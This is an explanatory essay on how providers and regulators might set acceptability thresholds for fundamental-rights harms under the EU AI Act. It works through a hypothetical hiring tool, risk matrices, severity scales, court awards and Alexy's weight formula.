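# Setting acceptability thresholds for non-physical harms that lack a common unit

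## Why rights harms have no injury rate, and who must still set a limit

An acceptability threshold determines whether a remaining risk passes or fails. Engineers and regulators have set such thresholds for decades for physical dangers, such as those from chemical plants, railways and machine tools. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies the practice to software and extends it from health and safety to fundamental rights. A company that wants to sell a high-risk AI system in Europe will have to judge whether the discrimination or loss of privacy that the system may still cause, after every safeguard, is small enough. The same question arises for manipulation (influence that bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's reasoning) and epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to form true beliefs or to be believed as sources of knowledge). Physical safety offers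 a method for all four harms, but that method depends on counting injuries.

### How a physical limit works

In engineering, a risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. For example, if a metal press without a guard would kill its operator with a probability of 1 in 500 a year, a guard that stops 95 per cent of those accidents leaves a residual risk of 1 in 10,000 a year.

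In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), put the limit for workers, outside exceptional groups, at a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year. For members of the public, on whom somebody else imposes the risk, it put the limit at 1 in 10,000. HSE regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups. Between that level and the limit, an operator may run the risk only after reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable. The risk from the press is a tenth of the workers' limit, but its owner must still look for reasonable improvements.

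These numbers are conventions. A worker who spends forty years at the 1 in 1,000 limit has a nearly 4 per cent chance of dying from the job, and another regulator could well have judged that too high. The limit is still usable because HSE fixed the severity at one death, which leaves only the probability to estimate. Deaths are dated and certified, so anyone can count them, and by convention each has the same weight. Lesser injuries can be included once people agree how many equal one death. The British rail industry, for example, has long counted ten major injuries as one death.

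### One hiring tool, four harms

Software that sorts job applications is one of the high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Suppose a retailer receives 10,000 applications a year, 6,000 from men and 4,000 from equally qualified women, and its tool forwards 1,320 men (22 per cent) and 680 women (17 per cent) to recruiters. If it had forwarded both groups at the same 20 per cent rate, 800 women would have gone through, so the shortfall is 120. The discrimination could be counted as 120 lost places, or as 4,000 women scored by a rule that was biased against them. Nobody can identify the 120 women, even afterwards, because the difference in rates shows up only in the totals, whereas a fatal accident has an identifiable victim.

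The tool also infers from gaps in CVs that 300 applicants have been ill or pregnant, and recruiters view the inference for 3 of them. The number of privacy harms is 3 if the harm is exposure, 300 if it is drawing and keeping the inference, and 10,000 if it is searching applications for health information at all.

Manipulation is even harder to count. Suppose a chat assistant attached to the tool shows 600 successful candidates a countdown to a fake deadline and asks them to accept a starting salary before it runs out. Some would have accepted anyway. Others accept less than they could have got, and most of them will never find out, so they won't report the harm.

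Finally, the tool lowers the scores of people who truthfully report work abroad or in a family business if it cannot match that work to a company register. This is an epistemic harm, because their truthful accounts are discounted. Recruiters who read only the tool's summaries suffer another epistemic harm because they get a false picture of who is applying, and it is hard to imagine a unit for measuring that harm.

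### Three gaps

The retailer's difficulty is really three difficulties, and a remedy for one does not repair the others.

Harms of a single kind have no unit of degree. The retailer may be sure that dropping a woman from the shortlist is worse than ranking her third instead of second, but it cannot tell how many times worse, so it cannot add such cases up. A severity scale from low to high only puts them in order. Courts do put sums on these injuries, but a threshold built on those sums would set a price at which an employer may carry on discriminating. Nobody treats compensation that way. A tribunal awards it to a rejected applicant in response to a wrong already done.

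Different kinds of harm have no common exchange rate. Suppose the vendor could cut the shortfall from 120 women to 40, but only if it first collected data on every applicant's ethnicity and disabilities to find out where the scoring goes wrong. It would need sensitive information from 10,000 people to give 80 women back their places. EU legislators faced this kind of trade in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets a wider range of companies process such data to detect and correct bias, though only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. The regulation therefore permits the trade in some cases but doesn't set a rate for it.

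The same event can harm one person more than another. One applicant is embarrassed when a tool infers her pregnancy, while another loses her livelihood. Even if every loss were the same size, adding them up would still be a problem because rights belong to individuals. Finding better jobs for 9,000 applicants does not justify the harm to the one whose illness the tool exposed. HSE's limits on individual risk are partly a response to the same problem in safety regulation. They hold that no ordinary worker should bear a risk above 1 in 1,000, however much everyone else gains. To set a similar cap for rights harms, a regulator would first need a quantity to measure.

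### Comparing without a common unit

Philosophers often call two things incommensurable when no shared scale measures both. People can sometimes still compare such things and have reasons for where they set a limit. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), used the word more strictly, for pairs of options where neither is better and the two are not equal either. He tested for this with a small improvement to one option. Suppose the vendor has two versions of the tool, one with the smaller shortfall and one that keeps less data, and cannot call either better. Now the second version deletes its data a day sooner. If the two had been equal, that change would make the second version better. Usually the vendor still cannot call either better, which shows that the two were not equal. Raz did not infer that choosing between such options is irrational. A person can have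 reasons to reject the bad options and may still have several sensible ones left.

Ruth Chang's introduction to *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997) distinguishes things that lack a common unit from things that cannot be compared at all. No unit measures both Mozart's creativity and Michelangelo's, but Mozart was plainly more creative than a hopeless painter. If that painter improved by small steps until he was Michelangelo's equal, it is hard to see which step would make him impossible to compare with Mozart. Chang proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". For the hiring tool, it is similarly clear without a common unit that rejecting every disabled applicant is worse than showing a recruiter three people's old job titles. In close cases, neither philosopher guarantees that one option is better, and two careful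 companies may set different limits without either having made a mistake.

### What Article 9 asks for

None of this relieves the provider of its duties. The AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, add any risks found by monitoring after sale, and adopt measures in response.

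Paragraph 5 requires the provider to reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, until it "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify a level or who does the judging. It does specify the order of measures. The provider must first design the risk out as far as technically feasible (lawyers have argued for years over similar wording for medical devices), then control what is left, then inform and, where appropriate, train the organisations that will use the system.

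Paragraph 8 is stricter and requires providers to test before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. For the retailer's tool, someone must write down how large a shortfall would be a failure before seeing the test result. Paragraph 3 slightly narrows the duty to risks that development, design or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce.

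These duties do not bind anyone yet. Regulation 2026/1744 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product safety law. A hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly after that date, but systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. The European Union gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the amendments.

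### A standard with criteria and no levels

In EU product law, legislation usually states the goals and a harmonised standard supplies the detail. If a company follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities initially assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, drafts the standards for AI.

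CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management, prEN 18228, went out for comment in May 2026 as *AI Risk Management* (2026). It requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but, according to its scope, "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The contents list includes clauses on the management policy behind the criteria, on setting and updating criteria for residual risk, and on criteria for the overall residual risk. The last two match the two judgements in Article 9(5). An annex on fundamental rights has a part on criteria for interferences, meaning any limitations of a right, whether or not they are justified. Another annex covers objective evidence for the criteria. Both annexes are "informative", which in standards means that they give guidance without binding requirements. The separate treatment of rights suggests that the drafters did not expect the ordinary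 procedure to work for them without further guidance.

A definition that the draft adapts from the Act supports the same conclusion. An incident is serious if a person dies or suffers serious harm to health, or if it infringes obligations that protect fundamental rights. Harm to health must reach a certain degree to qualify, but for rights the test is whether the law was breached.

The arrangement comes from ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk management standard better known as ISO 14971. It has the same scope sentence, with "manufacturers" in place of "providers", and the AI draft takes its definition of the risk management file from it. The lack of a specified limit matters less in medicine, because a maker of infusion pumps can look up how often earlier pumps injured patients, and the European amendment to the standard ties the maker's criteria to the safety requirements of medical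 device law. The provider of a hiring tool follows the same procedure but has no such injury records to use.

The draft is not yet a standard. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which follows the committee's work, reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) that the committee finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission ahead of public comment. Comment periods then varied by country. Finland's ran from 10 May to 9 July 2026, according to the Finnish standards association SFS (2026), and the notice for the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), lists 11 September to 11 November. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* showed a planned publication date of 30 March 2027. That leaves little time after the comments, but CEN and CENELEC agreed in October 2025 that a draft that wins the vote at the comment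 stage can be published without a second formal vote, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025).

Past delays are a reason for caution. The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, only one had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

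### Who is entitled to draw the line

Critics object that neither a standards committee nor a company has the standing to decide how much discrimination is tolerable. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) points out that standards bodies are private associations, mostly led by industry, and that the people affected by AI systems have no role in the process. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard, although the EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

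They also argue that a fairness threshold in a standard would set a permitted level of discrimination, which they consider legally unacceptable. A company that met the threshold could then call its product "fair enough" and stop improving it. They would let regulators and judges decide whether a score is acceptable.

Galvagna (2023) reached a similar view in *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, after interviewing experts who were mostly members of the committee's own working groups. Most people in those groups are company employees, and her interviewees said that the time commitment, the opaque process and the dominance of industry voices were barriers to civil society groups. She acknowledges that she interviewed few people, but her comparison with older product law does not depend on the interviews. EU legislation on watercraft itself sets maximum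 noise levels in decibels, because the legislature should define the permissible exposure to a hazard. Article 9 sets no comparable limit. In September 2025 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, responded to a civil society complaint by opening an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability when it adopts these standards (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025).

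The draft contains no thresholds, as Gornet and Maxwell asked, but this leaves the decision to the provider rather than a judge. Galvagna observed that where standards are absent, such choices generally fall to individual companies, and a standard without levels has the same effect. The provider sets the criteria and measures its own product against them. For many high-risk systems, it also carries out the conformity assessment itself, with no outside auditor. A firm that earns money from the release has a weaker claim to decide on the applicants' behalf than the committee had.

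Somebody must decide before release whether a result such as the retailer's shortfall of 120 is acceptable. Courts mostly cannot, because a judge rules on a case that somebody has brought, usually about people the tool has already sorted. A vendor that declines to set a limit out of respect for the legislature has in practice accepted whatever the test showed.

This argument seems to show that the provider must draw a line, but not that the provider's line is correct or should be final. It supports a provisional decision, which the provider fixes before testing and records with its reasons, so that a regulator or a court can overturn it later. A more political route would be for the Commission to set the levels. Gornet and Maxwell note that the Act lets the Commission write its own common specifications where harmonised standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. That would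 put a public institution in charge, though its officials would lack a common unit for these harms, as the retailer's vendor does.

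## Grading the severity of harms that cannot be counted in one unit

Vendors and Commission officials who grade a harm first have to decide what counts as one occurrence of it. Recruiters at the retailer viewed a health inference about 3 of 10,000 applicants in a year. The probability of that harm is 0.03 per cent per application. If the tool runs ten checks on each application and the vendor counts checks, the probability falls to 0.003 per cent. Assuming the cases are independent, someone who applies five times in the year faces a probability of about 0.15 per cent, and the chance that it happens to at least one applicant that year is about 95 per cent. On a scale that calls anything below 1 per cent "unlikely" and anything above 90 per cent "almost certain", the same three incidents can therefore receive either the lowest or the highest grade.

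The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it does not specify which event the probability refers to. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, compare this gap to a forecast of a 40 per cent chance of rain. The forecaster may mean that it rained at some point on 40 per cent of similar days, or that rain will fall for 40 per cent of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain. In their social media example, a single post may do very little harm to a user's mental health, so a platform that assesses posts one at a time finds almost no risk, even if the posts together pose a serious one.

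Picking whichever interpretation gives a company the classification it wants has been called "risk hacking". Providers have a motive to do this because Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act lets them avoid most of the high-risk duties by declaring that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk. A hiring tool that profiles applicants does not qualify for this exemption. Under Article 9, providers also assess their own residual risk.

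Besides choosing which event to measure, a provider can understate a risk by equating probability with observed frequency. It can then test very little, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. If the vendor runs 300 test applications and finds no harmful case, the result is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of about 1 per cent, or 100 applicants a year at the retailer. Gasiola and colleagues do not document any company doing this, so their argument is a warning about incentives. They recommend making estimates under several interpretations of probability, and they mention the upper end of the confidence range as an option for anyone who would rather overestimate a risk than miss it.

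Two figures would supply most of what an acceptability threshold is missing: the number of people harmed in a year and the yearly probability of harm for the most exposed person. A vendor can make either figure look small by itself, but making both look small is much harder. The vendor should also write down the harmful event before testing, in a sentence such as "a recruiter views a health inference about an applicant who did not disclose it".

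### Combining severity with probability

Once the event is settled, the Act's word "combination" still needs to be interpreted. Gasiola and colleagues distinguish three readings, which can lead to different decisions on the same facts.

Suppose the vendor is worried about two things. A leak could publish the health inferences about all 300 applicants, with a probability of 0.1 per cent a year. The tool's summaries could mislead recruiters about who is applying, with a probability of 50 per cent. The vendor gives the leak a severity of 1,000 and the misleading summaries a severity of 5, with no real basis for either number.

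Expected risk is the sum of each harm's probability multiplied by its severity. The leak scores 1 and the summaries score 2.5, so the summaries are the larger risk. With a threshold of 2, the leak would pass without further discussion. An extreme harm can always pass this way if someone estimates a low enough probability for it.

A balancing analysis considers the expected risk together with the benefits of the system's purpose, how far a regulatory measure would reduce the risk, and what the measure would cost. The summaries save recruiters time. The retailer has no legitimate purpose for the health inferences and could delete them at little cost, so the leak is harder to defend despite its lower score. The Act's exceptions support this reading. It bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace but allows them for medical or safety reasons, although the intrusion on the worker is much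 the same.

Under a severity-first approach, the vendor grades severity, sets a cut-off and estimates probabilities only for the harms above it. With a cut-off of 100, the vendor keeps the leak on its list and drops the summaries. If it had screened by probability first, with a cut-off of 10 per cent, it would have done the opposite.

Gasiola and his co-authors prefer to combine balancing with an approach that considers severity first, and they argue that the Act already implies this. Article 5 bans the police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions, and the ban does not depend on how likely harm is. Annex III selects uses with serious potential effects, and low probability matters only afterwards, when a provider applies for the exemption in Article 6(3). Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, put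 severity first because an assessor cannot estimate how likely an impact is before saying what it is.

The legal argument is good evidence of how the legislature sorted systems into classes, but weaker evidence of what a provider must do under Article 9, which does not prescribe an order for judging residual risk. The practical argument seems to carry over better. For rare and severe harms, the probability is usually the least reliable number in the file, and when expected risk is calculated, a low probability can offset high severity. Judging severity first also has a drawback. A severity cut-off excludes slight harms even when they affect very many people, unless the number of people affected counts towards severity. The scales now in use differ on whether it does.

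### The scales in use

Most methods for grading the severity of harms that lack a common unit go back to the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the commentary to the principles, severity depends on an impact's scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its "irremediable character". An impact is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the victims to a position at least as good as the one they had before. According to the UN human rights office's guide to the principles, an impact can be severe on just one of these grounds. A company that cannot deal with every impact at once should start with the most severe ones and those that delay would make irremediable.

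The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) applies the same criteria to AI. It is non-binding guidance for public bodies and companies on risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its measure of scope includes how long the effects last as well as the number of people affected, and "reversibility" replaces irremediability. Assessors go through each possible impact for each affected group and ask who would suffer it most acutely. When the same event hurts some applicants more than others, the assessor can grade the effect on the more vulnerable group separately, so an average does not hide it.

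The Council of Europe leaves the method of combining the grades to the authorities or the project team. It mentions numerical methods, matrices and rules as options, and suggests that any method account for both grave effects on few people and slight effects on many. A team that wants a pass/fail threshold has to set its own.

Catalonia's data protection authority has a more mechanical procedure, a model for fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs). Article 27 of the AI Act requires these assessments from some organisations that use high-risk systems, including public bodies. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Politecnico di Torino, led the project behind the model, and the authority presented it to the Catalan parliament in January 2025, according to DigiMed's *FRIA model* (2025). In October 2026 the authority released free software for the model. Users choose the rights at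 stake, enter four ratings for each one and add safeguards, and the software recalculates the residual risk on a four-level scale, according to Rijo's *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (2026).

The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form that joins the fundamental rights impact assessment to the data protection impact assessment required under EU privacy law, uses a series of tables to rate the risk to each right. One table combines probability and exposure to give the likelihood of harm. Another combines the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to overcome it to give its severity. A last table combines likelihood and severity to give the overall risk to that right. Each of the four initial ratings has four levels, so there are 256 possible combinations, and each receives one of four grades of overall risk.

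The Catalan chain counts exposure, the share of people a system affects, as part of likelihood, while the UN's and the Council of Europe's criteria count the number of people affected as part of severity. The retailer's tool searches all 10,000 applications for health information. Suppose each search is a slight intrusion that the applicant never notices. Under the Council of Europe's criteria, the number of applicants can raise the severity, so the harm may remain under consideration after a severity-first cut-off. In the Catalan chain, severity stays low because the gravity is low and there is little to repair, so the same cut-off removes the harm. Neither arrangement is wrong, but a cut-off of "high severity" has no fixed meaning until the company names the scale, and grades from one scale cannot simply be moved to another.

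Malgieri and Santos object that many existing methods explain severity with synonyms such as gravity, intensity or magnitude. They also want assessors to grade interferences with rights rather than violations, because interferences come in degrees, while courts treat a violation as a yes-or-no matter. An assessor can rank four interferences with private life, for example, without putting a number on any of them. Staring at someone in a crowd is a slight interference. Filming them there is worse, filming them in their living room through an open window is worse still, and filming them on the toilet is about as severe as such an interference can be.

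For less obvious cases, they propose three groups of questions, with answers of low, medium or high:

- How serious is the breach in law? The assessor looks at its duration, scope and reversibility, at whether it breaks several rules at once, and at any ranking in the legislation. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, caps fines at 10 million euros or 2 per cent of turnover for some breaches and at twice those figures for others.
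- How serious do people think it is? This covers society at large, the affected group and the individuals concerned.
- What changes in people's lives? Lost income counts, and so do time spent putting things right, damage to health or relationships, and missed opportunities.

The retailer's secret health inference would probably score high on legal severity, because the GDPR gives health data special protection. It might score low on consequences for the 297 applicants whose inference no recruiter viewed. Their perceptions are harder to assess because they do not know about the inference, a problem Malgieri and Santos acknowledge. Malgieri and Santos also acknowledge that counting broken rules can mislead. For example, a company that fails to tell people they can withdraw consent breaches at least four GDPR provisions that all express the same duty.

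They do not offer a formula for turning the answers into one grade. They think the assessor must look at the interference as a whole, and that any number has to rest on human judgement of the circumstances. This makes two assessors more likely to disagree, but it leaves a record of reasons that a regulator can examine.

### Why multiplying grades misleads

Many organisations want a single score anyway, so they number the grades and multiply severity by likelihood. An ordinal scale ranks harms without measuring the distance between them, so the grades can carry any numbers that keep the order. Suppose harm X has severity grade 4 and a likelihood of 1, while harm Y has severity grade 2 and a likelihood of 3. If the four severity grades carry the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, X scores 4 and Y scores 6. If they carry 1, 2, 4 and 8, X scores 8 and Y still scores 6, so X now ranks above Y.

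| | Severity grade | Likelihood | Score with 1, 2, 3, 4 | Score with 1, 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm X | Highest | 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Harm Y | Second lowest | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

Y ranks above X in the first version and below it in the second, although nobody has learned anything new about either harm. With a threshold of 5, X would pass and Y would fail before the relabelling, and both would fail after it. The doubling scale has a precedent in the legal theorist Robert Alexy's formula for weighing rights against each other, which uses values of 1, 2 and 4.

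If one harm is at least as severe and at least as likely as another, and worse in one of the two respects, it ranks higher whatever positive numbers are assigned to the grades. A matrix with four grades on each side has 16 cells and therefore 120 pairs of cells. In 84 of those pairs, the order is the same whatever numbers are used. In the other 36, which are also the pairs people are likely to argue about, one harm is more severe and the other more likely, and either can rank higher depending on the numbers chosen.

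Risk matrices have problems even where severity has a unit. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than a tenth, because very different hazards share a cell. He also showed that matrices can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. In a simple matrix with both axes running from 0 to 1 and a boundary between low and high at 0.5, a hazard with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is rated medium because its probability is high. A hazard with a probability of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 is rated low because both values are low. Yet the second hazard's expected loss (probability times severity) is 0.14, more than twice the first's 0.065.

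Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than choosing at random when severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common. Harms to rights often follow this pattern, since small intrusions are much more common than ruined careers.

Engineers have answered part of the criticism. E. S. Levine's *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012) argued for logarithmic axes, on which each grade might stand for ten times as much as the one below. A hazard that is one grade more severe and one grade less likely then has roughly the same expected loss, so the diagonals of the matrix match real differences in risk. Nijs Jan Duijm's *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (2015) favoured plotting hazards on continuous scales, which avoids the crude boundaries between cells. Both methods work for a chemical plant, where a company can distinguish one death from ten. For the hiring tool, someone would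 have to know, for example, that exposing a pregnancy is ten times as bad as exposing an old job title, because otherwise the grades on a logarithmic scale are only labels.

The Catalan model's tables avoid multiplication if its designers fill in each cell by judgement. This is an improvement because a critic can point to one cell and ask why high gravity and low effort produce a given grade, but the cells can still be wrong. Rijo reports that the authority warns that results depend on the information and assessments the organisation enters.

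Gasiola and colleagues are more optimistic about deriving numbers from rankings. Each time a court decides that one right outweighs another in a given case, it reveals part of an order, and they think that enough rulings, together with a coarse scale, could help to quantify severity. But even a long ranking does not show how far apart its items are. To work that out, a court would have to compare gambles, such as a one in ten chance of a grave intrusion against the certainty of a mild one, and judges rarely face cases in that form.

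An assessor can also work without scores. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, suggest describing how an organisation might deploy a system, moving from general scenarios to specific ones, and then asking which obligations and rights each scenario affects. Where rights conflict, the assessor argues for a priority, which later facts can overturn. This is slower than using a matrix, especially when there are many harms to rank, but it fits what ordinal grades can support. A vendor can use the grades to screen for severity and settle the secure comparisons, then argue the contested ones in words.

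### Money as a stand-in

Valuing harms in money would supply both the missing distances between severity grades and a common unit, and courts already award sums for injuries of this kind. However, as Gasiola and colleagues point out, the European Commission concluded in its impact assessment for the AI Act that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in monetary terms. They also cite a case in which a court did put a monetary value on a privacy harm.

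In *Bindl v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court ordered the Commission to pay 400 euros to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred to the United States. His internet address was sent there when he signed in to a Commission website through Facebook. If the retailer used that figure, its privacy harm would be priced at 1,200 euros if it counted the 3 applicants whose inferences recruiters viewed, 120,000 euros if it counted the 300 inferences, or 4 million euros if it counted the 10,000 searches. The retailer would therefore still have to define the event. It is also unclear whether the court measured the harm very exactly, since it awarded the amount Bindl had requested for the transfer.

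British employment tribunals use a tariff, the Vento bands, to compensate for injury to feelings caused by discrimination. For claims brought from April 2025, the lower band ran from £1,200 to £12,100 and covered less serious cases, such as an isolated act. The middle band went up to £36,400, and the upper band, for the worst cases, went up to £60,700. The bands are in effect an ordinal scale with a range of awards attached to each level. Judges set the distances between levels by convention, much as the rail industry decided that ten major injuries equal one death.

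The convention leaves a lot of room for judgment. In the case that gave the bands their name, a tribunal awarded the police officer Angela Vento £50,000 for injury to feelings, and in 2002 the Court of Appeal cut it to £18,000 on the same facts. The bands have since risen largely with inflation, so a higher figure today does not mean judges now think discrimination is worse. Tribunals compensate lost earnings separately, so the bands leave out part of what a rejected applicant loses.

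An award measures what a court thinks will compensate a particular claimant for an injury after she has proved a breach. It does not measure how likely the breach was or how much money anyone would have accepted to undergo the injury, and it omits everybody who never claims. At £12,100 each, the retailer's shortfall of 120 women would come to £1.45 million. But nobody can identify those women, and if two applicants sue and win that amount each, the retailer pays £24,200. A company that set its threshold by expected payouts would tolerate sixty times as much discrimination as one that counted every lost place, and still more if it became better at hiding the reasons for its decisions.

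Malgieri and Santos object to using damages as a general measure of severity because it makes interferences that cause no economic, physical or mental loss look insignificant. The EU's Court of Justice has moved some way from treating such interferences as insignificant. It has held that the GDPR sets no minimum level of seriousness for non-material damage, and that fear of misuse of personal data can qualify as such damage. These rulings help claimants, but they don't give companies a threshold below which they can disregard a harm.

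Break-even analysis calculates how much avoiding an intrusion would have to be worth to justify the price of a safeguard. The US government's guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4 (2003), recommends it for benefits that nobody can price. If a safeguard costs 200,000 euros and spares 1,000 people an intrusion, it is worth buying if avoiding each intrusion is worth at least 200 euros. If everyone consulted puts that value somewhere between 300 and 5,000 euros, the retailer can justify the safeguard without settling on an exact figure. The Bindl award of 400 euros offers some support because it exceeds the 200-euro threshold, though it concerned a transferred internet address, which is a different intrusion from an inferred illness.

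Whether this method gives a clear answer still depends on the event. If the safeguard protects 1,000 people who each had a 10 per cent chance of suffering the intrusion, it prevents about 100 intrusions and the break-even value rises to 2,000 euros per intrusion. That value is within the range of opinion, so the calculation no longer settles whether the safeguard is worthwhile.

The break-even test can also justify only adding a safeguard, not leaving one out. If the next improvement would be worth its cost only if preventing an intrusion were worth at least 50,000 euros, the retailer knows that the improvement is expensive, but not that the remaining intrusions are acceptable. The system may be one that nobody should release. Article 9 also requires providers to design risks out as far as technically feasible and doesn't mention the value of preventing each intrusion, so a safeguard can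 fail the break-even test and still be compulsory.

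## Ruling some harms out absolutely

Break-even analysis assumes that a large enough benefit would make an intrusion acceptable. A prohibition instead rules out treating a person in a certain way, however much others would gain. The vendor then only has to find out whether its tool treats anyone that way, without working out how bad the treatment is.

### Why gains to others may not count

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave this idea its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He saw rights as "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of minimising rights violations. On this view, no one may expose one applicant's illness to prevent the exposure of two others. People often accept pain now for their own later benefit, as when they go to the dentist. But if a retailer exposes one applicant's illness so that others are hired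 faster, she is harmed and their gain does not compensate her.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He meant that a government may not override a person's right merely because people would be better off overall. Otherwise the right would be useless whenever a majority stood to gain from ignoring it.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned this way in 2006, when it struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. One reason was that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects to save people on the ground. Safety regulators count lives, but the court did not compare the number of people on board with the number below.

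Both philosophers left room for emergencies. Huemer (2010) notes in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that Nozick nearly took back his absolutism in a footnote that leaves open whether a constraint still holds when keeping it would lead to catastrophe. Dworkin accepted that a government may override a right in order to protect other people's rights, prevent a catastrophe or even secure a clear and major public benefit. These concessions matter little to the retailer, because faster hiring is an ordinary benefit.

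### The essence of a right, and everything short of it

EU law on fundamental rights combines an absolute limit with weighing. Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights permits laws that limit rights, but every limitation must respect the "essence" of the right, and no purpose can justify a law that destroys that essence.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show how narrow the essence of a right is. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court examined a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where. It found that the directive left the essence of privacy intact because the companies did not keep the content of the messages, but it still annulled the directive as disproportionate. In *Schrems* (2015), it held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of privacy.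 There is little guidance for cases that fall between these two. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of the court's case law that found no clear framework for the essence of either privacy or data protection.

An interference that spares the essence must still pass the proportionality test. The Charter binds EU institutions and member states, so a private vendor mostly meets the test through legislation such as the GDPR, but it can apply the same steps to its own product. Take the tool's habit of inferring illness or pregnancy from gaps in CVs:

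1. Is the aim legitimate? The retailer wants staff who can work the shifts it needs to fill, which is legitimate.
2. Is the measure suitable? The inference must actually help to predict who can work those shifts.
3. Is it necessary? If the retailer could learn as much by asking every applicant about availability, the inference fails here, however useful it is. Data protection regulators have fined companies over this step.
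4. Is it proportionate in the narrow sense? The benefit must be important enough to justify the interference.

The first three steps do not require a common unit, because only the fourth weighs different values against each other. Before the fourth step, the vendor has to rank two ways of achieving the same aim by how intrusive they are, which is usually easier than weighing privacy against staffing.

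### Alexy's weight formula

Robert Alexy devised his formula to show that the fourth step can be rational. His rule is that the more one right suffers, the more important the competing right or interest must be. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, grades interferences as light, moderate or serious and gives the grades the values 1, 2 and 4. He grades the importance of the competing interest on the same scale, by asking how badly that interest would suffer if the interference did not take place. A further value expresses how reliable the factual assumptions on each side are: 1 if they are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. With equally important rights, the formula is:

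**weight of the right = (intensity of interference × reliability) ÷ (importance of competing interest × reliability)**

The full version also multiplies each side by an abstract weight, because some rights, such as the right to life, rank above others whatever the facts of the case. These weights cancel out when they are equal.

Suppose the vendor defends the health inference as a way to prevent understaffing. Secretly inferring an illness is a serious interference, and it certainly happens, so that side scores 4 × 1 = 4. Preventing understaffing is moderately important, and the only evidence is a small pilot that makes the benefit plausible, so the other side scores 2 × 1/2 = 1. The ratio is 4 ÷ 1 = 4, and the right prevails because this is above 1. It would give way if the ratio were below 1. A ratio of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which Alexy leaves to the legislature's discretion.

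Better evidence would not make the feature acceptable. If the benefit were certain, the result would be 4 ÷ 2 = 2. If it were both certain and of the highest importance, the result would be 4 ÷ 4 = 1. With equal abstract weights, then, a benefit can at most equal a serious and certain interference with a right on this scale.

Alexy also describes a finer scale of nine grades whose values double from 1 to 256. His example of the least justifiable interference is life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street, which scores 256. It would score only 8 if the grades rose in equal steps from 1 to 9 and were subtracted instead of divided. He prefers doubling because he thinks a right's resistance should grow faster than the intensity of the interference. At the top of such a scale, weighing gives nearly the same results as a prohibition.

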